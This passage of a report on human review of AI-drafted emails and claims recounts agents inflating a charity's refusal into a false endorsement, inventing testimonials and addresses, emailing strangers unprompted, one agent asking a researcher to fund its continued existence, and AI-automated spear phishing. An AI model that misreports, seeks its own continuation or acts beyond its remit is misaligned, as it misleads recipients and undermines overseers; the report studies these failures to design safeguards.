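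Pike posted the message on the social network Bluesky with an obscene reply, and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received. The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people wasn't a kindness. According to an AI Digest summary, the agents had counted 157 acts and received one confirmed warm response by Christmas Day. A language model wrote that summary, which carries a warning about inaccuracies.

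In an earlier run of emails to charities and games journalists, the agents had made up most of the addresses. The thank-you email to Pike had the right address, was polite, and identified its sender as an AI. A reviewer who checked only those things would have approved it. To refuse it, she would have needed to ask why a stranger's software should write to Pike on Christmas Day and what he would gain from it. Seeing the other programmers on the list would also have helped, because a thank-you note looks less personal when dozens of others are going out.

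Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, responded by changing the agents' prompt and messaging them to stop sending unsolicited emails. AI Digest describes the new rule as a ban on emailing anyone who had not contacted the agents first. Binksmith soon extended it to contributions and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He acknowledged to Willison that the change should probably have come sooner, but thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Binksmith also defended the experiment as a way to learn how agents pursue open-ended goals.

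The new rule was an instruction, so it had the weakness Summer Yue discovered when her agent deleted her email. Willison at first thought the project should have disabled the email accounts instead, but then realised that agents with unrestricted use of a computer could open a free webmail account.

Willison's larger objection was that the agents could write to strangers without human review. He thinks only a person should decide to contact a stranger. He repeated the point in May 2026 in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, a comment on a café run by an AI agent. The agent had sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders, and had sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison (2026) argued that operators should stay in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people. Agents have also written unprompted to researchers who study AI. One asked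 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to help pay for its continued existence, according to *This isn't a Turing test scenario* in Tom's Guide.

Some recipients are more tolerant of email from agents. The software company DB Pro received two such emails and described them on its blog as relevant, brief and open about how they were produced. It suggested that an agent should contact only people its owner would have contacted personally. The charity's reviewer could apply that test to each name. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Sloan (2026) complains about mail from people who have apparently told an AI to find 500 recipients and flatter each one. The test would rule out most of that mail. Sloan argues that such messages also make it harder for sincere senders to be heard. This would affect the charity, since 62% of the journalists in Muck Rack's survey prefer a one-to-one email.

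### Recipient checks in code

An allowlist is a list of permitted recipients. Sample code from Nylas checks the domain of every recipient, including those on CC and BCC, against a short allowlist. If any domain is not on the list, the program rejects the whole message, which stops most invented addresses. But if the list included the domains of both the *Gazette* and the *Herald*, the program would not catch an email sent to the Helen Marsh at the wrong paper.

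To catch such errors, Nylas recommends a dry run, in which the agent writes messages and chooses recipients but the program sends nothing. The operator checks at least 14 days of proposed recipients by hand. But the sample code returns only the main recipients, so the operator would have to add copied recipients to the output to see everyone who would get a message.

A fixed allowlist doesn't work for first contact. The charity wants to write to 200 people it has never emailed. If they aren't on the list, the program blocks the whole campaign. If the charity adds every address the tool proposes, the list will include the tool's mistakes. For sales tools that email any prospect, Nylas recommends dropping the domain check and relying on volume caps, human approval and checks for unusual activity involving a recipient. The charity could also build a temporary allowlist from the exact addresses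 its reviewer approves, and delete it when the campaign ends.

Replies are easier to control because the tool already knows who wrote. Nylas advises taking the recipients from the original message and letting the model supply only the text, so an instruction hidden in a journalist's email can't add a new recipient. Since April 2026, operators have also been able to set rules on Nylas's own servers that block forbidden messages before they reach the email provider. According to Nylas's *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026), a rule can distinguish new messages from replies, so an operator can let an agent reply in existing conversations but not start new ones. Such a rule would have been a firmer version of the AI Village's new policy, at least for email sent through Nylas. The rule recognises a reply by its link to an earlier message, so the operator still needs to check the recipients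 in case the agent has added one.

A suppression list names the people a tool must never write to. The tool should check the list when it proposes a target and again just before sending, in case the person opts out in between. An exact match on the address should block the message, but a match on the name alone should only alert the reviewer. Otherwise the *Herald* reporter's request would prevent the charity from writing to someone with the same name at the *Gazette*. The alert is useful because a journalist who opted out at one newspaper may since have moved to another and got a new address.

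A volume cap limits the damage from whatever the other checks miss. Nylas suggests starting with 50 emails an hour and 200 a day from each mailbox. The charity's first 200 emails would then take at least three hours, which gives the first recipients time to complain before the last emails go out. The cap should count recipients. Nylas's sample code counts calls to send instead, so one message to 300 people uses only one of the 50. A cap like this would not have protected Pike, because the busiest agent sent only about 30 emails a day, according to AI Digest.

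### When the operator means harm

The operator runs the gate and all these controls. Somebody who wants to defraud 200 people can put them on the allowlist, empty the suppression list and raise the cap. The gate even helps him catch mistakes that might have made a victim suspicious. Requiring a second reviewer may stop one dishonest employee, but it does little if the whole organisation is dishonest.

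Heiding and colleagues' 2024 experiment tested phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up information. Of the people who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, compared with 56% of those whose email a person had reviewed. The reviewers mostly made minor changes. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference is less than one person, far too little to show whether review had any effect on clicks. The experiment also didn't test whether an approval gate can stop bad messages, because the reviewers were trying to make the emails more convincing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates in a journal, but the models date from 2024.

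A much larger field experiment in 2026, with 7,741 participants, showed that fraudsters don't need a human reviewer for their messages to work. Personalised phishing emails that AI produced without human involvement got 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues report a larger effect in the abstract of their paper, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, where they write that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Human-made attacks still did best. However, the researchers used only simple models, and the participants had received security training and knew they were in a study, so BIFOLD expects higher click rates in less controlled conditions.

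Someone other than the operator has to look for bad intent. The language model's provider can refuse an openly fraudulent request, but it can learn little from one polite email because, as Heiding and colleagues point out, a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. The provider has more evidence of intent if it can see the goal and the whole target list.

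Email and outreach platforms can verify who holds an account and whether that person controls the domain in the sender's address. They can also track complaints, failed deliveries and sudden bursts of messages to strangers, and suspend an account that shows them. Harassment is harder to detect this way, because a harasser may send one person a few polite messages a week. The platform may learn of the harassment only if it accepts complaints from people who aren't its customers. It should then block the sender from every account the operator holds, and keep the block in a list the operator can't edit.

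The recipient's email service can also use AI to check incoming messages. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would have about a 15% chance of letting all 18 through, but it would block about 20 of the charity's 200 emails.

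Accurate personal details don't show that a message is honest. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 US workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%, while reporting declined among those who chose not to open it. Wrong or out-of-place details made participants more suspicious, so an honest charity that gets a journalist's job wrong may look like a fraud. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and may behave differently with their own inboxes.

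Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the public information that others can link to an email address and including personalised attacks in security training. Journalists can't easily follow the first suggestion, because they publish their addresses so that strangers can send them stories. Before they open a link or use a figure, they can still check who is writing by calling the organisation on a number they have looked up themselves.

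## Approving the factual claims

An email can reach the right Helen Marsh and still include false statements. The charity's 200 emails contain 1,000 claims, and each claim can be wrong in five ways, which need different checks.

The model may have made up the fact. For example, it might write that Eastmoor council sold a playground to a developer, although no page it opened mentions a sale. The reviewer can catch this by asking for the source, unless the model makes that up too and cites a nonexistent report with a plausible title, author and date. Searching for the report usually shows whether it exists.

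Errors that involve real sources are harder to spot. The council may well have published a report that mentions 19 playgrounds, but the figure may cover the whole county. The link works and the number is on the page, so only somebody who reads the passage will notice. A source can also support a claim that is no longer true, such as a spending figure from two years ago. Comparing the two won't reveal this error because they agree, so the reviewer has to check the source's date and whether a newer source exists.

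A claim can also grow stronger as the tool repeats it. Suppose a councillor says that some playgrounds "may have to close". The tool's notes record that the council plans to close them, and the draft email announces the closures. Each version looks close to the one before, so the reviewer has to compare the draft with the councillor's own words.

### How a refusal became a global deployment

The AI Village agents made this last error many times in 2025, before one of them emailed Rob Pike. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four agents running on Claude models attempted about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anybody. If the staff had fixed the addresses without checking the claims, many more people would have received false statements.

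On 20 October, the staff set the agents the goal of reducing global poverty as much as possible, which led to the charity emails. The Claude Opus 4.1 agent built a web tool for checking which benefits a person could claim, and the agents promoted it to charities. They had contacted more than 50 organisations by the end of 28 October, according to the timeline in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). Only Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, gave a real answer. Two of its representatives wrote separately to two of the agents, and both turned the tool down.

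Over the following emails, the refusal became an endorsement:

| Where the claim appeared | What it had become |
|---|---|
| Heifer's reply to the Sonnet 4.5 agent | Heifer can't accept the request, and its selection procedure is complex. |
| Sonnet 4.5's reasoning | The reply shows that Heifer "read and reviewed our tool". |
| Sonnet 4.5's report to the other agents | Heifer declined the tool but "validated" it, which is "social proof". |
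| Sonnet 4.5's emails to other charities | Heifer finds the tool "valuable", and its senior director tested it. |
| Haiku 4.5's emails | Heifer has fully adopted the tool. |
| Opus 4.1's emails | The tool is "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". |

A reviewer who could see Heifer's reply could have stopped the claim at the third row, when Sonnet 4.5 reported to the other agents, because the reply contained no validation. No email had repeated the claim yet. Stopping it there would have required a gate on research notes. With a gate only on outgoing messages, the reviewer would have caught it in the first email that used Heifer as an endorsement.

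She might have missed it if she had compared the emails with the agents' notes. Opus 4.1's memory contained both the refusal it had received and Sonnet 4.5's "social proof", and the agent didn't reconcile them. A reviewer who looked up Heifer there could have found apparent support for the claim. The project's timeline has the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the timeline's summary that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Tekofsky quotes the replies and rejects that reading.

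In one email, Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but another AI agent had run the test. Heifer's reply neither confirms nor denies that Heifer ran it, so the reviewer would also have needed the record of the test to correct the claim.

The emails to games journalists promoted a word puzzle that the agents had copied from the New York Times game Connections. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the puzzle as a warm-up, Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed it, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. None of these claims came from a misread reply. In its reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 described the numbers only as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". A reviewer could have exposed any of these claims by asking for the name of one teacher or one hospital.

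Sonnet 4.5 began with a falsehood, telling the maker of a games channel that it had followed him "for years", but the other Claude agents were accurate for roughly the first five to ten emails. A reviewer who switched off approval after finding five of their emails accurate could have missed most of the errors that followed.

Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning and avoids calling the claims lies. The models are now old, and agents running on two other companies' models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, sent only seven emails each, too few for a fair comparison. Gemini's emails were truthful, while GPT-5's included made-up endorsements.

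### Checking a draft claim by claim

A claim-level gate makes each statement a separate item to settle. It could work like this:

1. A model splits the draft into single claims, and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, with names and dates in place of "they" and "last year".
2. The tool attaches the passage it relied on, with the page's address and date. Ordinary code confirms that the passage appears word for word in a saved copy of the page.
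3. A model that sees only the claim and the passage labels the claim as supported, refuted or not found.
4. The reviewer gets every claim that the model didn't label as supported. She corrects it, deletes it or attaches a better source.
5. The sending program holds the email until every claim is settled. If anybody changes the text, the changed claims go back to the second step.

Code has to confirm the passage because a model can misquote a page even when copying from it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) used a model to pull quotations from legal documents and, as a similar precaution, accepted only those that matched the original exactly.

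*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) also uses the three labels, in a set of 3,396 claims about court decisions for testing automatic checkers. "Not found" covers details that fit the case but don't appear in the decision, such as a plausible date for a motion or the name of a trial judge. A checker that could answer only "true" or "false" would have to guess about these. For the charity, "not found" should mean the claim can't go out yet, even if it later proves true.

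Suppose the tool drafts this paragraph for Marsh at the *Eastmoor Gazette*:

> Your recent article described the council's plans to cut its parks budget. Eastmoor ran 19 playgrounds in 2020 and runs only 11 now. The council spent £62,000 on their upkeep last year, and councillors vote on the new budget on 24 February. The Eastmoor Parents' Forum supports our campaign.

The check might turn out as follows, if the model skipped the instruction to replace "last year" with a date:

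| Claim | Passage attached | Label | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh wrote about planned cuts to the parks budget. | Her article in the *Gazette* | Supported | Accept |
| The council ran 19 playgrounds in 2020. | "In 2020 the council ran 19 playgrounds." | Supported | Accept |
| The council runs 11 playgrounds now. | "We run 14 playgrounds. Three are shut for repairs until April." | Supported | Change to 14 |
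| The council spent £62,000 on upkeep last year. | "We spent £62,000 on playground upkeep last year", in a report from two years ago | Supported | Find the current figure |
| Councillors vote on the budget on 24 February. | "24 February: full council meeting" | Not found | Accept, once the reviewer has found the vote on the agenda |
| The Parents' Forum supports the campaign. | "Thank you for your email. Our committee can't take this on." | Refuted | Delete |

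The gate works for the last two claims. The reviewer finds the agenda for one and deletes the other, which is the charity's equivalent of the Heifer email. But two false claims pass the automatic check, and the reviewer may never look at them. For one, the model subtracted the three playgrounds under repair from 14 and accepted the result, although the council still runs those three. For the other, it matched "last year" in the claim to "last year" in the report without accounting for the report's date.

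Simple code could catch both. The number 11 doesn't appear in the passage, so a rule could send every calculated figure to the reviewer. Another rule could send her any claim about the present or a recent year whose source is more than a few months old. These rules don't help when the source is wrong, because a support check tests only whether the claim agrees with the passage. The tool's own notes shouldn't count as a source either. If they did, Opus 4.1's claim about Heifer might have passed.

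The reviewer still has to read the whole paragraph, because "ran 19" followed by "runs only 11" implies that the council closed eight playgrounds.

### How well automatic checkers perform

Legal research offers one of the better tests of such checkers, because a citation in a court document refers to a specific decision and often a specific page. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in US appeal courts before 2022 and put errors into half of them. They invented citations, attached the wrong case name, changed the page number, altered a word or two of a quotation, or misstated what the court had decided. They added 300 statements by language models about decisions in real cases, then asked AI systems to find the errors in a test set of 390 items.

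GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it worked as an agent that could search a legal database and the web, and 58.2% when it could not search. Most of the agents found over 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names, which a search can confirm. GPT-5 also found 83.2% of the misstated decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, because many decisions' official page numbers are available only in commercial databases.

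GPT-5's detection rate came with many false alarms, and only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Of the passages flagged by Claude Code, an Anthropic agent tested here with the newer Opus 4.8 model, 76.1% contained an error, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. If 50 of the charity's 1,000 claims are false and a checker performs as GPT-5 did, it finds 42 of them and misses eight. It also flags at least 60 true claims, and probably many more, because only one in 20 of the charity's claims is false, compared with about one in four citations in the benchmark.

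The agents raised some false alarms because they treated a case's absence from a database as proof that it didn't exist. The test set included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of US court decisions, failed to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. The charity's checker could likewise flag a correct claim about a small council that publishes its minutes only as scanned images. The approval screen should therefore distinguish "the page contradicts the claim" from "the tool could not find a page".

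A checker that treats any search result as proof can make the opposite mistake and accept a reference to a work that doesn't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that appear only because other papers cite them, with no trace of a real publication. They also regard invented references as the easy part of the problem, because a reference either exists or doesn't. Checking whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it is much harder, and claims in journalism or policy documents often have no index to search.

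### When checking is already a professional duty

Lawyers had to check their citations long before AI could write them. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Carla Wale, a law library director at the University of Washington, explains that the rules of professional conduct require lawyers to read the cases they cite. Some courts now explicitly require everyone who files a document to check its citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new rule requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

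False citations still reach the courts in large numbers. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material made up by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software. In April it had listed a little over 1,200. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the firm LawDistrict of 3,609 individual errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. People without a lawyer accounted for 60% of the US cases, so many of the filers had no professional training in checking citations.

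An error can survive a successful check if nobody reviews the correction. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a Louisiana lawyer's brief, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer asked Claude, which had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were either absent from the court decisions or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000. A claim-level gate would have sent the corrected quotations back to be checked as new claims.

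People still need to check answers from tools that look up real documents before answering. UNC Law Library cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research products of this kind gave made-up or wrong content in 17% to 33% of cases.

Academic authors are also responsible for their references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that don't exist, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's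 *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

Topaz began the project after making the mistake himself. He told a Chinese newspaper, in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the citations because he knew chatbots make them up. He missed one the chatbot had inserted. He told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an editor at the journal spotted it after it had passed several layers of peer review.

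Specialists in language models make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those appeared at the most recent conference.

### Why these counts give no detection rate

Courts and journals see only the errors that escaped the author's own check, and they notice only some of those.

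Suppose one lawyer's chatbot invents 100 citations and he removes 90 of them. Another lawyer's chatbot invents ten, and he files them all unread. Both have filed ten false citations. If judges notice four in each case, the public record will show four for each lawyer, although the first caught 90% of his chatbot's inventions and the second caught none.

The court figures leave out most invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons: many go unnoticed, many of those that judges notice don't appear in a decision, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. Charlotin also states that his database does not track all fake citations. The breakdown by type likewise depends on what judges notice. Invented cases make up 53% of the recorded errors, perhaps partly because a judge can discover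 with one search that a case doesn't exist, while detecting a subtle misstatement of a real decision takes careful reading.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, and says the problem is accelerating. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true, since one compares US totals with the previous year and the other compares successive quarters. Neither shows whether lawyers have become more careful, because judges may have started looking harder for errors or grown tired of writing about them, and the models change too. When Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to successive default versions of free ChatGPT, the share of invented or mismatched citations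 fell from around 25% to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. A lawyer who used these versions and always checked citations the same way would have let through very different numbers of errors over time.

Even in a systematic search of published papers, the number of invented references found depends heavily on the method. The *Lancet* audit covered only references with an identification number from the PubMed database, which excluded 23% of them. Invented papers are probably more common among those without one. Zhao and colleagues instead measured how many references they couldn't match to any known work, and subtracted the rate from before people used language models. They estimate that PubMed Central, the archive that the audit drew on, gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the audit found in more than three years. Across four large collections,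 they estimate 146,932 for 2025, partly by assuming that the trend up to August continued.

A statistical estimate of how many references are false doesn't identify which ones are, so a person has to confirm them one by one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented through a conservative manual check.

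Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring how often the screening after an author's own check catches errors. They estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv, a large archive of papers that haven't been peer reviewed, passed its moderators. When biology preprints later appeared in journals, 85.3% of their invented references remained in the published version. However, arXiv's moderators don't systematically check references, and the journal figure leaves out papers that the journals rejected. Neither figure covers errors that authors removed before submitting.

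In the same research, papers with more authors had lower rates of invented references. Extra readers may catch more errors, but large teams may also rely less on AI to find literature, and the data aren't sufficient to separate the two effects.

### Whether people open the sources

To measure how well people detect false claims, researchers have to know beforehand which claims are false. Several experiments have used claims whose accuracy was already known and varied the evidence that people saw.

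*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Some saw passages retrieved by a search system, and others saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with explanations worked faster. But when the explanation was wrong, people tended to follow it. Asking ChatGPT to argue both for and against the claim reduced this problem, but didn't make people significantly more accurate than the passages did. Showing an explanation together with the passages was no better than showing the passages alone.

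In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 308 participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations meant to mislead changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did.

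Outside experiments, people rarely follow links. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. When a search page included an AI summary, people clicked on one of its sources in 1% of visits. They had no duty to check the sources, so the charity's reviewer would presumably click more often. But a gate that offers only a link still depends on her clicking it, up to 1,000 times in this campaign.

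The charity's approval screen should therefore show the source passage beside each claim. There is less reason to add the model's explanation. AWS's advice to show reviewers the agent's reasoning makes sense for actions, but reasoning about a factual claim can mislead them. For example, Sonnet 4.5's explanation that Heifer had "read and reviewed our tool" would have given a reviewer a reason to approve a false statement. If the charity wants to include the explanation, the screen could show it only after the reviewer has read the passage and recorded her judgment.

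## Approving the wording and the decision to send

Suppose the charity's reviewer has confirmed that Helen Marsh of the *Eastmoor Gazette* is the right target, and has corrected the false claims in the draft. The tool now proposes this email:

> Dear Helen,
>
> Your article on the parks budget was a pleasure to read, and I'm sure you are as angry about the cuts as we are. Eastmoor ran 19 playgrounds in 2020 and runs 14 now. The council spent £54,000 on their upkeep last year, and councillors vote on the new budget on 24 February. We can offer you our national figures as an exclusive. Priya Shah's son broke his arm on a rusty swing in Mill Park, and you could ask her about it.
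>
> Tom Reed, press officer

The recipient is right and all five claims are true, but the charity still shouldn't send this.

The most serious problem is that the email omits Eastmoor's 2022 handover of five playgrounds to a housing association, which still runs them. Both counts are accurate, but Marsh will probably conclude from them that five playgrounds have closed, when none has. Checking the claims one by one won't reveal this, because the handover doesn't contradict any of them.

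The offer of an exclusive is a promise that nobody at the charity authorised, and the tool has made the same promise to the other 199 journalists. The reviewer can't discover the repetition by reading one email. She also can't check the promise against a source, as she could a playground count, so she has to know what the charity is willing to do.

Priya Shah told the charity about the accident in confidence, and the tool found her story in the office files. The claim's accuracy does not justify making it, because a true story about her son invades the family's privacy more than an invented one would.

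Tom Reed has never read Marsh's article, so the opening gives a false impression of who wrote the email. Its tone is also wrong for a council reporter, who has to appear neutral and may resent a stranger telling her she is angry.

The decision to send needs a fresh check of what has happened since the reviewer approved the wording, because an email can go out of date while it waits. Suppose the reviewer has approved a reminder for Thursday, and on Wednesday the council drops the cuts or Marsh phones to say she isn't interested. Code can cancel the reminder when a reply arrives by email, but it can't respond to the phone call unless somebody records it.

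### The same errors in replies to patients

The best evidence on this kind of review comes from medicine. Many US patients write to their doctors through an online portal. In some hospitals, a language model drafts the reply, and a doctor or nurse can edit and send the draft or write a new reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts, seven of them in working hospital systems.

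Several of these studies found problems like those in Tom Reed's email. One tested GPT-4 on messages about patients aged 12 to 17, some written by a parent or another adult. The model recognised the adult writers 76% of the time. Fewer than 1% of its drafts disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. In another study, researchers compared replies to angry or unhappy patients and warned that the AI drafts could escalate an emotional conversation.

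In a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee, respondents were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had helped to write it, but they still wanted to be told. If journalists feel the same way, the charity would lose a little goodwill by saying that software drafted its emails, but would risk losing more by hiding it.

### Why reviewers overlook what is missing

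A missing warning is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong number because nothing in the text points to it. She has to work out what a good message would contain and compare the draft with that. She is less likely to do this when the draft is fluent, because it already looks finished.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied nine eye doctors in India who answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Different doctors answered each question in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft by GPT-4o, and giving the model instructions to revise its draft. One doctor said that when writing from scratch she always wondered "Am I forgetting something?" When the doctors had a draft, they concentrated on its contents. When they edited directly, they made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions. One doctor would have told patients to wait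 two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

The drafts were long, so the doctors may have added little partly because little was missing. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the edited drafts as more complete, more accurate and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. A doctor typing a quick reply forgets things too. But these were general questions, which a model can answer well without knowing anything about the patient. It has more chances to leave out something important when the right answer depends on one person's circumstances.

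Shan Chen and colleagues tested replies to questions from 100 invented cancer patients, each with a medical history. Six radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts by GPT-4 without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They considered 58.3% of the drafts fit to send unchanged. But according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, 7.1% could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could have led to death. Hu and colleagues describe the risk from the 7.1% as severe harm or death. Most often, these drafts left out advice to seek urgent care. The rest of such a reply can be sensible, so a doctor who checks only what the draft says may find nothing to correct.

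The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the doctors had written themselves. The doctors often kept the model's explanations, presumably because they found them useful. The resemblance suggests that the drafts strongly influenced what the final replies covered, which is a problem when a draft leaves out the most important instruction. It doesn't show whether the doctors fixed the dangerous omissions.

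Readable prose may also discourage editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which researchers edited paper abstracts for a hypothetical conference. When the researchers didn't know the source, they found AI-written abstracts more readable than human-written ones and edited them less. When they knew the source, they edited both about equally, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts. A "drafted by AI" label may therefore do little to make the charity's reviewer edit more. However, the trial measured how much researchers edited, not how many errors they missed, and a well-written abstract may need fewer changes.

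### What clinicians did with the drafts

All seven studies in working hospitals tested GPT-4 inside Epic's medical records software. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these pilots show how clinicians treated an early tool, and their usage rates shouldn't be used to estimate those of current tools.

Clinicians used few of the drafts. In three pilots, they started from the draft 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the time. The 17.5% rate rose to 35.8% at a later follow-up, after nurses had joined the group. In the same pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. These rates generally count clicks on "Start with Draft" rather than "Start Blank Reply", so a doctor who read a draft, took an idea from it and then started a blank reply would count as not having used it.

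The drafts didn't save measurable time either. One pilot found no change in the time clinicians spent reading messages, writing replies or completing them. In another, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. In every study in the review that compared lengths, the AI's text was longer than the clinicians' own. Even so, clinicians in some pilots reported less mental effort and exhaustion, perhaps because starting from a draft is less tiring than writing from scratch.

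The low usage doesn't show that the gate was strict, because clinicians turned drafts down for their tone and relevance as well as their accuracy. The pilots didn't establish how many of the rejected drafts contained errors, or how many errors remained in the ones clinicians sent, so they don't provide a detection rate. Other researchers planted errors in patient messages to measure one.

Doctors can also more easily replace a draft with their own reply, because they have to answer the patient anyway and know how to do it. If the charity's reviewer rejects all the tool's drafts, she has to write 200 emails herself, each about a council she may know nothing about. So she is likely to accept drafts that a doctor would have discarded.

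More recent research shows the same pattern, with some signs of improvement. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published up to September 2025. They found low adoption in real use, inconsistent time savings, and a nearly universal need for clinicians to edit drafts before sending. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians compare Epic's drafts for 51 messages with those of two systems built on newer models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a four-point scale of how much editing a draft seemed to need, Epic's averaged 2.38 and the others 1.46 and 1.41. The researchers didn't measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

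### The Dartmouth estimate

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing AI drafts would need, without observing clinicians edit them. Their study, the largest on the subject, drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural US health system. They used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages for testing.

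For each test message, the researchers had a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the AI's draft. Another model then compared the two sentence by sentence. The method treats anything in the draft that the clinician didn't write as a future deletion, and anything only the clinician wrote as a future addition. It produces two measures:

- Precision, *P*, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep.
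- Recall, *R*, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains.

The final score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two sentences match. Then *P* is 0.2, *R* is 0.4 and the score is about 0.27. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing.

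However, one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as the draft for another clinician. By this measure, a doctor would have to rewrite most of a competent colleague's answer. In practice she would probably leave much of it alone, as the Indian eye doctors did when the draft's advice differed from their own but wasn't completely wrong. The score measures how far a draft is from what one clinician would have written, so it probably overstates how much clinicians would change.

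The researchers explain in their paper that their hospital network did not permit them to use their models for live messages, although Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the impression that the portal was already using AI drafts. In later work, they plan to study the time doctors actually spend editing.

The comparison of what the replies contained is more useful to someone designing a gate. These are the shares of replies with each type of content:

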